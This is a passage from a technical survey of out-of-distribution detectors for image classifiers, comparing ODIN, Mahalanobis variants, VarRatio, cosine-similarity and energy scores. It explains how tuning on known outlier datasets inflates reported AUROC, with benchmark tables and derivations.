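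Accuracy depends on both the score and the cut-off, and OD-test sets both on the first outlier dataset. A score could rank all of the third dataset's images above the ID images and still have poor accuracy if the cut-off is in the wrong place. The drop to 68% therefore combines errors from the score with errors from the cut-off, and a deployer can avoid the cut-off problem by setting the cut-off on ID data.

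### The same two detectors, tuned elsewhere

Techapanurak and colleagues tested the same idea with AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. They trained a DenseNet and a Wide ResNet five times each on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, and tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on one OOD dataset at a time. The detailed results are also in *Supplementary Material to "Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Cosine Similarity"*, which accompanies the conference version of the paper.

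Each row of the supplement's results probably names the test dataset and averages over the others as tuning sets, although the supplement describes the named dataset as the tuning set. MSP has no constants to tune, and its average and spread in each row match, to the last digit, its published result with the named dataset as the test set. If so, the rows can be compared with the conventional results, where tuning and test images came from the same dataset. The table gives AUROC in percent for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

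| Network | Test outliers | MSP | ODIN, tuned on same set | ODIN, tuned on others | Mahalanobis, tuned on same set | Mahalanobis, tuned on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | TinyImageNet (resized) | 77.1 | 88.1 | 86.1 | 96.8 | 75.3 |
| DenseNet | SVHN | 77.4 | 91.6 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 68.9 |
| DenseNet | Food-101 | 84.4 | 90.8 | 83.9 | 67.1 | 62.7 |
| Wide ResNet | TinyImageNet (resized) | 76.7 | 86.3 | 84.6 | 97.8 | 88.3 |
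| Wide ResNet | SVHN | 79.8 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 98.0 | 86.7 |
| Wide ResNet | Food-101 | 89.3 | 90.8 | 83.8 | 91.2 | 80.5 |

With the DenseNet, the Mahalanobis detector loses 28 points on house numbers and ends up below MSP. Its results also vary widely with the tuning set, with a standard deviation of 30 points around an average AUROC of 69%. Because AUROC can't exceed 100%, a spread that wide means some tuning sets left the detector worse than guessing.

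Results are better with the Wide ResNet, where the Mahalanobis detector still beats MSP by 7 to 12 points on TinyImageNet and SVHN after tuning on other datasets. ODIN loses only about two points on TinyImageNet with either network, probably because the other tuning sets include crops of TinyImageNet images and two collections of similarly resized photographs. On SVHN, ODIN loses more than ten points, and on Food-101 (photographs of dishes) it falls below MSP.

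The best tuning set also depended on the OOD dataset used for testing. For resized TinyImageNet, good choices included two collections of scene photographs and, surprisingly, Gaussian noise. For Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothes, the best choices were a dataset of handwritten digits and one of letters in various fonts.

The choice of tuning dataset can reverse a comparison between methods. On the DenseNet with SVHN, Mahalanobis beats ODIN by five points if both are tuned on SVHN, but ODIN wins by eleven points if both are tuned on other datasets. Mondal and colleagues found similar ranking changes among newer detectors in February 2026.

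The Mahalanobis detector can also be tuned on adversarial examples made from ID images instead of OOD samples. The supplement reports results for this mode too, and they vary widely across three versions of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. On the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC was 97.7% for resized pictures, 87.0% for cropped pictures and 67.1% for the same crops with a thin black frame. With constants tuned this way, the detector did worse on the framed crops than on the unframed ones, although the frame should make them easier to recognise as OOD. The authors suspect that the method works only when the adversarial examples resemble the real outliers.

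### Holding out a whole dataset

These experiments don't show whether a detector tuned and tested on SVHN does well because it was tuned on outliers of any kind or because it was tuned on SVHN in particular. Lee and Kang separate these two explanations in a preprint of October 2026.

They split the ID validation images into halves $A$ and $B$, and each OOD dataset $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. They then fit the same detector in two ways:

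$$w(t) = \text{AUROC on } (B, t_b) \text{ after fitting on } A \text{ and } t_a$$

$$h(t) = \text{AUROC on } (B, t_b) \text{ after fitting on } A \text{ and the halves } u_a \text{ of all other datasets } u$$

The first is the within protocol. It tests on images that the fit never saw, so memorising individual pictures does not help. But all SVHN pictures show house numbers, and they came through the same cameras and the same cropping. A detector that has learned to recognise SVHN will pass. The second protocol is whole-dataset hold-out. Both use the same ID images for fitting and the same images for testing, so any difference comes from having seen the test dataset. With $n$ OOD datasets, the inflation is the average difference:

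$$I = \frac{1}{n} \sum_t \big( w(t) - h(t) \big)$$

Lee and Kang measured it for fits of increasing size, on 11 ImageNet classifiers with five OOD datasets and on six CIFAR-100 architectures with six OOD datasets. The smallest fit tunes the constant $\alpha$ in MahaVar. The middle fits combine 13 summary numbers, such as the distance to the nearest class average, the energy score and the gap between the two largest logits. The largest use the full feature vector. The starting point is VarRatio, their constant-free score, which is not fitted to outliers. In the table, "Linear" means a weighted sum fitted with a penalty on large weights, and AUROC is in percent.

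| Fit | Fitted numbers | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (VarRatio) | 0 | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 1 | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| 13 summary numbers, linear | 13 | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| 13 summary numbers, neural network | about 140,000 | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| All features, linear | hundreds to 2,048 | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |
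| All features, neural network | several hundred thousand | 99.08 | 91.41 | 94.21 | 74.54 |

On CIFAR-100, the linear fit on all features reaches 94.51%, which looks like a large advance. On an unseen dataset, it reaches 74.70%, six points below VarRatio. Anyone who chose between the two using the within protocol would therefore pick the detector that does worse on unseen data.

Tuning does better on ImageNet. The same fit keeps 91.65%, 2.5 points more than VarRatio, and beats VarRatio on all 11 classifiers. Fitting on real outliers from other datasets therefore did help with new ones, although the gain was smaller than the almost ten points measured under the within protocol.

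The exaggeration is easier to see at a fixed threshold. With the linear fit on all ImageNet features, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images accepts 5.0% of outliers from the dataset used for tuning, but 35.3% from a new one. On CIFAR-100, the two figures are 26.2% and 79.8%. VarRatio accepts 41.7% and 72.7%.

The number of fitted parameters explains little of the inflation. On ImageNet, Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary numbers as input and increased the number of fitted parameters from 13 to about 540,000. Inflation rose from 1.9 to 3.6 points, and the held-out AUROC fell only from 90.2% to 89.8%. Yet the linear fit on all features, which has at most 2,048 parameters, has an inflation of 7.3 points.

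### Hiding which class is nearest

The input to the fit matters much more. For each image, Lee and Kang computed the distances to all the class averages and passed them to a linear fit, either unsorted or sorted. The unsorted distances stay in class order, so the fit can use the fact that an image lies close to "road" and far from "tulip". The sorted distances run from smallest to largest, which preserves how near the nearest class is but not which class it is. Both inputs also include the overall length of the rescaled feature vector, and the fitting procedure is the same for both.

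If the tuning outliers are photographs of places, many of them will probably lie near the CIFAR-100 classes "road", "plain" and "sea". A detector fitted on unsorted distances can then learn to treat images near those classes as likely outliers. This works well on other photographs of places but doesn't help with handwritten digits, which may lie near some other class. A detector fitted on sorted distances can't learn this shortcut because sorting removes the information about which class each distance belongs to.

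Unsorted distances inflated the AUROC by 8.3 points on ImageNet and 16.8 on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.1 and 6.8 for sorted distances. The inflation was larger for unsorted distances on all 17 classifiers. As a result, the usual comparison, which tunes and tests on the same OOD dataset, can mislead. With DenseNet on CIFAR-100, unsorted distances scored 4.6 points higher than sorted ones within a dataset (93.1% against 88.5%) but 13.5 points lower on a new one (68.2% against 81.7%).

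As expected, the sorted fit performs worse within a dataset, because sorting discards information. More usefully, Lee and Kang varied the amount and the kind of information separately. On ImageNet, widening the sorted input from 13 numbers to 1,001 added only 0.8 points of inflation, while switching from sorted to unsorted distances at 13 numbers added 9.2 points.

A detector with more inflated results can still do better on new datasets. On ImageNet, the unsorted fit averaged 90.1% on new datasets and the sorted fit 88.9%. This order reversed when Lee and Kang fixed the penalty on large weights instead of choosing it on part of the fitting data. On CIFAR-100, sorted distances were better on average under all the variants they tried. The experiment gives strong evidence that results were exaggerated, but weaker evidence about which input to use.

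### A length times an angle

For linear scores, a calculation shows where the inflation comes from. Assume that the features of ID and OOD images vary around their means in the same way, and rescale the features so that their standard deviation is one in every direction. Let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the ID mean to the mean of OOD dataset $t$.

A linear score has a weight vector $w$ and assigns each image the value $w \cdot z$, where $z$ is its rescaled feature vector. The average scores of the two groups differ by $w \cdot \Delta_t$, and within each group the score has a standard deviation of $\|w\|$. The separation in standard deviations is therefore

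$$d' = \frac{w \cdot \Delta_t}{\|w\|} = \|\Delta_t\| \cos(\text{angle between } w \text{ and } \Delta_t)$$

If the scores follow bell curves, then $\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Under the within protocol the fit knows $\Delta_t$. The best weights point straight along it, so the cosine is 1 and the separation is $\|\Delta_t\|$. Under hold-out, the fit only knows the average displacement $\bar{\Delta}$ of the other datasets, with larger datasets counting for more. Its weights point along $\bar{\Delta}$, and if $\theta_t$ is the angle between $\bar{\Delta}$ and $\Delta_t$, the separation is $\|\Delta_t\| \cos\theta_t$. Subtracting gives Lee and Kang's formula:

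$$d'_{\text{within}} - d'_{\text{hold-out}} = \|\Delta_t\| \, (1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

For a dataset at a distance of 2 whose direction differs from that of the others by 60 degrees, the within protocol gives a separation of 2 and an AUROC of 92.1%, while hold-out gives a separation of 1 and an AUROC of 76.0%. At 90 degrees, the tuning outliers are useless and hold-out gives an AUROC of 50%. The earlier example, with tuning outliers around 3 and real ones around −3, is the extreme case. Its distance is 3 and its angle is 180 degrees, so the separation is 3 under the within protocol and −3 under hold-out.

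The formula also explains the effect of sorting. Two OOD datasets that lie near different classes look alike once sorting removes the class names, so their arrows become nearly parallel. Across all the inputs Lee and Kang tested on ImageNet, the average cosine was 0.91 for those that hide the class and 0.42 for those that reveal it. The arrows had an average length of 1.61 and cosine of 0.891 for the 13 summary numbers, compared with 0.55 and 0.403 for 13 random directions of the feature space. From these averages, the formula predicts gaps in $d'$ of about 0.18 and 0.33, and the measured gaps were 0.17 and 0.41. The summary numbers separate the outliers more strongly but have a smaller gap because their arrows point in nearly the same direction across datasets.

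The predicted and measured gaps had a rank correlation of 0.973 over 274 combinations of input and ImageNet classifier, but the measured gaps ranged from three quarters to five thirds of the predicted ones. The derivation covers only linear scores, so it applies to the neural networks by analogy at best.

Lee and Kang present the formula as a way to tell which fits will inflate without running the hold-out test. This works only for datasets the practitioner already has, because $\theta_t$ depends on the average of the test outliers, which nobody can compute before those outliers arrive. A deployer who finds small angles among five public datasets still doesn't know whether the angle will be small for the outliers the model meets in a hospital.

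Tuning on more kinds of outliers helps. With unsorted distances on CIFAR-100, the average AUROC on a new dataset was 67.0% after tuning on one other dataset and 76.1% after tuning on five, and it was still rising at five. On ImageNet, it rose from 84.8% with one dataset to 90.1% with four. The angles shrank only a little, though, and on CIFAR-100 even the fit tuned on five datasets scored below VarRatio's 80.8%.

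### One constant on a designated dataset

Most current papers choose their constants once, on OpenOOD's designated dataset, which is much milder than the within protocol. Lee and Kang tested this practice by trying 26 values of MahaVar's $\alpha$ between 0 and 10, and found no inflation.

On ImageNet, the constant chosen on the designated dataset gave an average AUROC of 89.40%. Choosing it on the test datasets other than the one being scored gave 89.41%. On CIFAR-100, the two results were 80.74% and 80.73%. AUROC changed by at most 0.28 points for any ImageNet classifier. The changes varied more across CIFAR-100 architectures, from −1.19 to +0.52 points.

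With $\alpha = 0$, MahaVar reduces to Mahalanobis++, which averages 87.3% on ImageNet and 79.3% on CIFAR-100. Tuning $\alpha$ on one designated dataset raised these averages by about 2 and 1.5 points, respectively, which is direct evidence that tuning on OOD data can help. This result is also consistent with the formula, because $\alpha$ only balances two quantities that don't reveal the class, so its value can reflect little that is specific to the tuning dataset.

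Lee and Kang acknowledge in Appendix B that the datasets designated for tuning, OpenImage-O and TinyImageNet, are also test datasets. The procedure therefore tunes and tests on the same dataset for one of the five ImageNet test datasets and one of the six CIFAR-100 test datasets. The rest are held out from tuning.

That means a result of zero doesn't rule out a small advantage on the dataset used for tuning. When Lee and Kang chose $\alpha$ on each test dataset in turn, the inflation was 0.52 points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-100. If only the tuning dataset had this advantage, the averages would rise by about 0.1 and 0.26 points, which ordinary variation could hide. The result therefore doesn't support a paper that tunes on OpenImage-O and reports a gain only on OpenImage-O.

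For the other datasets, both ways of choosing $\alpha$ are legitimate, and the designated dataset worked as well as a pool of several. This comparison is close to what a deployer needs to know, but it covers only one constant in one family of scores, with one designated dataset per benchmark. Having few constants does not by itself guarantee that tuning will transfer. ODIN has only two, and it lost more than ten points on house numbers in the experiments of Techapanurak and colleagues. Their tuning sets included digits and pure noise, which probably explains part of the loss, since a broad collection of photographs is a better guide to other photographs.

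### The rule in domain generalization

Researchers in the neighbouring field of domain generalization had already met this problem. They train a classifier on several kinds of data, such as photographs and sketches, so that it works on a kind it has never seen, such as paintings. If they choose settings by testing on paintings, they have used data that were supposed to be new. Lee and Kang report that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2021) called any choice of settings that uses the test domain "oracle selection" and asked researchers to disclaim results obtained that way.

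In OOD detection, the rule would require a disclaimer on the original results of ODIN and the 2018 Mahalanobis detector, because their constants were tuned on data from the test datasets. It would also require one on any within-protocol result, even if the researchers kept the tuning and test images separate. OpenOOD's procedure would need the disclaimer only for the designated dataset.

The rule concerns disclosure, so it applies whether or not the choice did any harm. Lee and Kang measured the harm, which ranged from nothing for one constant to 20 points for a linear fit on CIFAR-100 features. A reader who knows only that a paper used the test domain can't tell those cases apart. Reporting the held-out result next to the usual one would show how large the harm was, but would require one more round of fitting.

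### OOD classes in the ID data

Tuning on known OOD images can make a detector look better than it is. Including the "OOD" class in the ID fitting data is a separate leak that makes it look worse. This can easily happen in near-OOD tests, where an experimenter holds out some classes of a dataset and treats them as OOD. If the detector still has a class average for a held-out class, images from that class will lie about as close to that average as ID images do to theirs. The Mahalanobis score then can't distinguish them from ID images, and AUROC drops towards 50%.

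The same thing happens on a smaller scale when an OOD dataset contains some images of ID classes. If a share $q$ of the supposed outliers belongs to ID classes, and the detector scores them like other ID images, the measured value is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1 - q) \, \text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + q \cdot 50\%$$

With $q = 10\%$, a true 80% becomes 77%. For this reason, OpenOOD supplies a cleaned subset of TinyImageNet for CIFAR-100. Lee and Kang used the full TinyImageNet validation set, which they note is slightly closer to the ID data. Both of their protocols test on the same images, so the overlap probably contributes little to the inflation they measured.

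Three of the 11 ImageNet classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that also supplied the classes of the near-OOD set SSB-hard, so they had already learned to recognise things that the benchmark treats as unknown. On SSB-hard, Mahalanobis++ reaches 79.5% to 87.1% with these networks, against 74.1% to 77.3% with three networks of similar size trained on ordinary ImageNet (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B). But the pretrained networks also do better on the other four OOD datasets, so familiarity with the SSB-hard classes may account for little of the gap.

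A direct test for the leak is to fit everything twice, once with the suspect class in the ID data and once without it, and score the same images as OOD both times. Holding out a whole dataset would not detect the leak, because the class stays in the ID data under both protocols. For a large public network, the test would require repeating the pretraining, so in practice a deployer can only compare the lists of pretraining classes and supposed outliers.

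## Detectors whose score has no constant to set

A score without constants has nothing to tune on a known OOD dataset, so tuning cannot inflate its reported results. It can still detect OOD inputs poorly, and its designers may have chosen the formula while looking at OOD results. Most of these scores work with an already trained classifier, but scaled cosine similarity requires training the classifier with a different last layer.

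### Scaled cosine similarity

An ordinary logit grows with the length of the feature vector $\phi(x)$. Techapanurak and colleagues keep only the angle between the features and the weights $w_c$ of each class:

$$\cos\theta_c = \frac{w_c \cdot \phi(x)}{\|w_c\| \, \|\phi(x)\|}$$

For example, the feature vector (3, 4) has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with the class weight vectors (0, 2) and (1, 0). Making the feature vector five times as long changes neither cosine.

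The cosines are too small to go straight into the softmax. With 100 classes, an image with a perfect cosine of 1 for its own class and −1 for every other would still get a top probability of only 7%, so training could never bring the loss close to zero. The network therefore multiplies the cosines by a positive scale $\kappa$:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{\kappa \cos\theta_c}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa \cos\theta_j}}$$

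In the two-class example, $\kappa = 10$ raises the top probability from 0.55 to 0.88. Face-recognition researchers had already used this formula, usually with a $\kappa$ chosen by hand. Techapanurak and colleagues let the network compute a separate scale for each image from the same features:

$$\kappa(x) = \exp\big(\text{BN}(w_\kappa \cdot \phi(x) + b_\kappa)\big)$$

Here $w_\kappa$ and $b_\kappa$ are extra weights that the network learns with all its others by minimising the usual cross-entropy loss. BN is batch normalisation, which brings values into a common range. The exponential keeps the scale positive.

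The OOD score leaves the scale out:

$$s_{\cos}(x) = 1 - \max_c \cos\theta_c$$

So $\kappa$ affects what the network learns and how confident its answers are, but has no direct effect on the score. Computing the score takes one pass through the network. In the reported timings, a batch of 128 images took 0.22 seconds on a Wide ResNet, compared with 0.61 seconds for ODIN and 1.61 seconds for the 2018 Mahalanobis detector, which both have to compute a pixel shift.

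### Fixed and predicted scales

Techapanurak and colleagues ran an ablation on a Wide ResNet, changing one component at a time. The table gives AUROC in percent, with resized TinyImageNet as the OOD data. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, refers to the last layer only.

| Scale | Final layers | Weight decay | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 16 | one | yes | 94.09 | 82.76 |
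| Fixed at 32 | one | yes | 96.53 | 89.02 |
| Fixed at 64 | one | yes | 87.06 | 95.66 |
| Fixed at 128 | one | yes | 62.02 | 94.82 |
| Predicted | one | yes | 95.16 | 91.30 |
| Predicted (full method) | one | no | 97.66 | 95.84 |
| Predicted | two | yes | 94.71 | 87.55 |
| Predicted | two | no | 89.90 | 86.96 |

A fixed scale of 128 works well on CIFAR-100 but gives only 62.02% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.66% for the full method. Someone would therefore have to set a fixed scale for each new dataset.

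The 36-point gap overstates the benefit of predicting the scale, because the two networks also differ in weight decay. When both networks use weight decay, the predicted scale does slightly worse than a fixed 32 on CIFAR-10 and more than four points worse than a fixed 64 on CIFAR-100. Prediction still protects against a badly chosen scale. The full method outperforms every fixed scale, but the ablation includes no fixed scale without weight decay, so it's unclear how much of that lead comes from prediction.

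The cosines may not be the main reason for the method's performance either. When the researchers multiplied the ordinary logits of a standard network by a predicted scale, AUROC reached 95.74% on CIFAR-10 and 88.70% on CIFAR-100, compared with 89.22% and 76.59% for MSP. They found this surprising and left open why the method works so well.

The new last layer also lowers classification accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 81.04% to 78.53% for the Wide ResNet and from 76.97% to 75.65% for the DenseNet. On CIFAR-10, it fell by less than 0.3 points for both. Techapanurak and colleagues suggest using the cosine network only for detection and a standard network for classification. This keeps the accuracy but requires training and running two networks.

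### Where the tuned Mahalanobis detector still won

The same paper compares scaled cosine similarity with the 2018 Mahalanobis detector on two networks, two ID datasets and nine OOD sets. The Mahalanobis detector's constants were tuned on samples of each test set, the most favourable condition for it, but it performed better in only 10 of the 36 comparisons.

Nine of those wins were on the Wide ResNet. With both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data, the Mahalanobis detector was better on resized TinyImageNet, TinyImageNet crops without the black frame, resized LSUN and iSUN (another collection of scene photographs). With CIFAR-100, it was also better on SVHN. Its largest lead was 2.6 points, on resized LSUN. The margin of the remaining win, on resized TinyImageNet with the DenseNet, was 0.09 points.

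These leads depended on tuning with the right data. On SVHN, with the CIFAR-100 Wide ResNet, the Mahalanobis detector was ahead by less than half a point, but its score fell eleven points in the cross-dataset experiments, where it was tuned on other datasets. Scaled cosine similarity stays at 97.5% because it has no hyperparameters to tune.

### Architecture chosen on OOD results

Techapanurak and colleagues tried several ways of predicting the scale and kept the one that worked best. They justify using a single final layer without weight decay by its AUROC on resized TinyImageNet, which is also one of their test sets. They therefore tuned the design on OOD data, although users don't have to repeat the tuning.

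The choices have large effects. Removing weight decay added 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 on CIFAR-100. Using one layer instead of two, with the better weight-decay setting for each, added 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.3 on CIFAR-100. The effect of weight decay also depends on the number of layers, since removing it made the two-layer network worse.

The finished design also beat MSP on other datasets, which is good evidence that it did more than fit TinyImageNet. With the CIFAR-100 Wide ResNet, it scored 97.5% on house numbers and 92.5% on photographs of food, compared with 79.8% and 89.3% for MSP. But the ablation compares the variants only on TinyImageNet, so a rejected one might have done better on house numbers. All the experiments use CIFAR images, so someone who trains the same architecture on medical scans is relying on a default from quite different data. The best fixed scale differed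 even between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

A related result on larger images is a reason for caution. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) took trained classifiers and divided each feature vector by its length before computing several scores. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC of MSP from 89.8% to 92.0%. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, MSP barely changed and the energy score fell from 87.5% to 64.9%. The comparison is indirect because these classifiers were trained without a cosine layer. Dividing by the length also makes their logits very small, so the energy score probably varies little between inputs.

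### Maximum logit and energy

Two simple scores use the logits of a finished classifier without turning them into probabilities:

$$s_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\max_c L_c, \qquad s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{L_c}$$

They are close relatives of MSP. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log \sum_c e^{L_c} = \max_c L_c - \log \max_c p_c$$

so the energy score differs from the maximum-logit score only by the logarithm of the top probability. Consider one image with logits 2, 1 and 0 and another with logits 10, 9 and 8. Their top probability is the same, 0.67, so MSP can't separate them. Their largest logits are 2 and 10, and the energy sums are 2.4 and 10.4, so both other scores rank the first image as much more likely OOD.

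This extra information helps if ID images raise all the logits together. Training doesn't enforce that, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the cross-entropy loss. This may be why the energy score performs so inconsistently. Across the 11 ImageNet classifiers that Lee and Kang tested, its average AUROC ranged from 52.5% to 90.4%, while MSP's ranged from 77.5% to 89.4%.

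The energy score, $-T \log \sum_c e^{L_c/T}$, is constant-free only by convention, because researchers usually set its temperature $T$ to 1. As $T$ approaches zero, the formula turns into the maximum-logit score, so comparing the two scores also shows the effect of the temperature. *Anti-Coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) compares them on ten ImageNet classifiers. On ResNet-50 the choice hardly matters, with an AUROC of 83.7% for energy and 84.0% for the maximum logit. On ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, using the default of 1 lowers AUROC by 16 points, from 73.8% for the maximum logit to 57.6% for energy, while MSP reaches 80.3%.

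### Two repairs to the Mahalanobis distance

The plain Mahalanobis distance has no constant to tune when it uses only the last layer, but it fails badly on some networks. Kim and colleagues measured an AUROC of 86.8% on ViT-B/16 (a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches), 66.6% on ResNet-50 and 51.6% on the compact MobileNetV2.

Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length, both for new images and for the training images used to compute the class averages and the covariance. On ResNet-50, Lee and Kang measured 84.9% for Mahalanobis++, 18 points above Kim and colleagues' result for the plain Mahalanobis distance. On ViT-B/16, the gain was only 1.6 points. The two groups used separate implementations, but their MSP results on these networks agree to within 0.1 points, so the comparison should be sound.

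Relative Mahalanobis, which Ren, Fort and colleagues proposed in 2021, subtracts a second distance:

$$s_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_c \, (\phi - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi - \mu_c) \; - \; (\phi - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (\phi - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of all training features, regardless of class. If an image is unusual in a way unrelated to the classes, both distances grow and their difference changes less.

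Relative Mahalanobis also assumes that outliers look like a blurred version of the training data, which seems more realistic for near OOD inputs than a uniform spread. For a Gaussian density, the squared Mahalanobis distance is minus twice the log density, plus a constant, so the difference between the two distances is a log density ratio. Its numerator, which represents the outliers, is one broad Gaussian over the whole training set.

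In the OpenOOD results that Park and colleagues compile, relative Mahalanobis raises the average AUROC over the plain Mahalanobis distance from 65.8% to 82.0% with CIFAR-100 as ID data and from 66.7% to 82.6% with ImageNet. With CIFAR-10, where the plain distance already works fairly well, the average rises from 87.9% to 91.4%.

### VarRatio

The distances to the other classes contain information too. An ID image usually lies near one class average and far from most others, so its distances vary widely. An unfamiliar image is more likely to lie about equally far from all of them. Let $d_c$ be the squared distance to class $c$ that Mahalanobis++ computes. VarRatio, the score that Lee and Kang used as their reference, is

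$$s_{\text{VR}}(x) = \log \min_c d_c - \log \operatorname{Var}_c(d_c)$$

With three classes, an image whose distances to the classes are 10, 50 and 60 has a distance variance of 467 and a score of −3.8. A second image, with distances of 40, 50 and 60, has a variance of 67 and a score of −0.5. The second image looks more like an outlier because its score is higher.

MahaVar's weighted difference of the same two quantities, $\min_c d_c - \alpha \operatorname{Var}_c(d_c)$, can rank images differently when the units of the feature space change. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.2$, that image A has a nearest squared distance of 10 and a variance of 20, and that image B has 8 and 5. The scores are 6 and 7, so B looks more foreign. Halving all lengths divides the squared distances by 4 and their variance by 16. The scores become 2.25 and 1.94, so A now looks more foreign.

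With lengths multiplied by any factor $\lambda$, the two scores change as follows:

$$\min_c d_c - \alpha \operatorname{Var}_c(d_c) \;\longmapsto\; \lambda^2 \big( \min_c d_c - \alpha \lambda^2 \operatorname{Var}_c(d_c) \big)$$

$$s_{\text{VR}} \;\longmapsto\; s_{\text{VR}} - 2 \log \lambda$$

In the weighted difference, the factor $\lambda^2$ in front does not change the order of the images, but the factor next to $\alpha$ changes the relative weight of the terms. VarRatio shifts by the same amount for every image, so it keeps the same order. In the example, halving the lengths multiplies both images' ratios by four.

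Lee and Kang confirmed the prediction for MahaVar by doubling and halving the feature space of each ImageNet classifier. The best $\alpha$ moved as expected on 10 of the 11 classifiers in both cases. Unmodified classifiers differ from one another by far more than this rescaling changes them. The ratio of average variance to average nearest distance was 6 on MobileNetV3 and more than 1,600 on version 2 of ResNet-50, so no single $\alpha$ in the original units can suit both.

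The geometry behind VarRatio is only partly clear. The class averages differ only in certain directions of the feature space. Any displacement outside those directions adds the same amount to every $d_c$, so it raises the nearest distance but doesn't change the variance. On CIFAR-100, the class averages don't differ in most directions. However, four of the ImageNet classifiers have no such directions, and VarRatio also improves on Mahalanobis++ there, so this effect can't be the whole explanation.

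### The exponent and the gain over Mahalanobis++

Stability under rescaling doesn't determine the formula. Lee and Kang could have multiplied the second logarithm by any number $\beta$, and rescaling would still shift all scores equally. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives Mahalanobis++, and $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$ makes the ratio unitless. They set $\beta = 1$ and describe this as a choice.

They then swept $\beta$ from 0 to 2 on the ImageNet test sets. Average AUROC was 87.34% at 0, 88.59% at ½ and 89.08% at 1. Tuning both $\beta$ and the floor for each classifier raised the average only to 89.63%. The best $\beta$ ranged from 0.3 to 2.0 across classifiers, but for most of them AUROC hardly depended on $\beta$. A $\beta$ of 1 beat the unit-free ½ on all 11 classifiers, and the paper gives no theoretical reason to expect that. The difference was below 0.3 points on eight of them, so any benefit the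 designers got from seeing test results was mostly small.

VarRatio beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of the 17 classifiers and lost by 0.02 points on the other, a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. Average AUROC rose from 87.3% to 89.1% on ImageNet and from 79.3% to 80.7% on CIFAR-100. FPR95 on ImageNet fell from 46.2% to 41.8%.

VarRatio's gains were uneven, which the count of 16 does not show. On ImageNet, it gained 9.4 points on MobileNetV3, 3.9 on ResNet-18 and 3.2 on version 1 of ResNet-50, but only 0.05 to 0.54 points on each of the other eight classifiers. Those three convolutional networks account for almost nine tenths of the total improvement, and someone using a modern transformer would notice little difference.

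A more flexible combination of the two quantities adds almost nothing. Lee and Kang fitted a weighted sum on all OOD datasets except the one they tested on. The weighted sum was 0.22 points better than VarRatio on ImageNet and 0.24 points worse on CIFAR-100.

### Against tuned detectors

OpenOOD version 1.5 includes a standard set of five OOD datasets for testing ImageNet classifiers. The following table takes the results for Mahalanobis++ and VarRatio from Lee and Kang, and those for the other detectors from Kim and colleagues. It covers the four networks where both groups' MSP results match. ASH-S, SCALE and Anti-coh are activation-shaping detectors, which rescale or prune the features before computing the energy score. Anti-coh is Kim and colleagues' own method. AUROC is in percent.

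| Detector | Tuned | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | no | 81.21 | 79.33 | 80.62 | 80.33 |
| Maximum logit | no | 84.00 | 72.15 | 77.08 | 73.80 |
| Energy, $T = 1$ | no | 83.71 | 64.20 | 72.05 | 57.63 |
| Mahalanobis | no | 66.58 | 86.74 | 86.77 | 87.30 |
| Mahalanobis++ | no | 84.94 | 88.40 | 88.39 | 88.19 |
| VarRatio | no | 88.18 | 88.86 | 88.51 | 88.66 |
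| ASH-S | yes | 89.53 | 23.63 | 22.89 | 26.60 |
| SCALE | yes | 90.24 | 63.58 | 68.31 | 64.32 |
| Anti-coh | yes | 90.65 | 83.29 | 82.92 | 86.32 |

The tuned detectors lead on ResNet-50. Anti-coh beats VarRatio by 2.5 points of AUROC on that network and accepts 38.7% of outliers at the usual threshold, compared with 44.1% for VarRatio. Anti-coh also reaches an AUROC of 90.6% on ResNet-101 and 87.3% on MobileNetV2, far higher than MSP, energy and the plain Mahalanobis distance.

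On the other three networks, VarRatio beats Anti-coh by 2.3 to 5.6 points, and even the plain Mahalanobis distance does better than Anti-coh. ASH-S falls far below chance, so it usually ranks outliers as more familiar than ID images. ASH-S and SCALE were designed for networks whose features are never negative, but these three networks have negative features. A deployer who picked either method from a ResNet benchmark and used it on a transformer would get much worse results than with MSP.

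Lee and Kang tested another group of tuned detectors, choosing each constant on the test sets for every classifier, which favoured the tuned detectors. The group included KNN, which measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image; ViM, which measures how far the features lie outside the main directions of the training data; and GEN, a form of entropy. On ImageNet, GEN did best of the group, averaging 86.0%, three points below VarRatio. On CIFAR-100, KNN came closest, averaging 79.4% against VarRatio's 80.7%.

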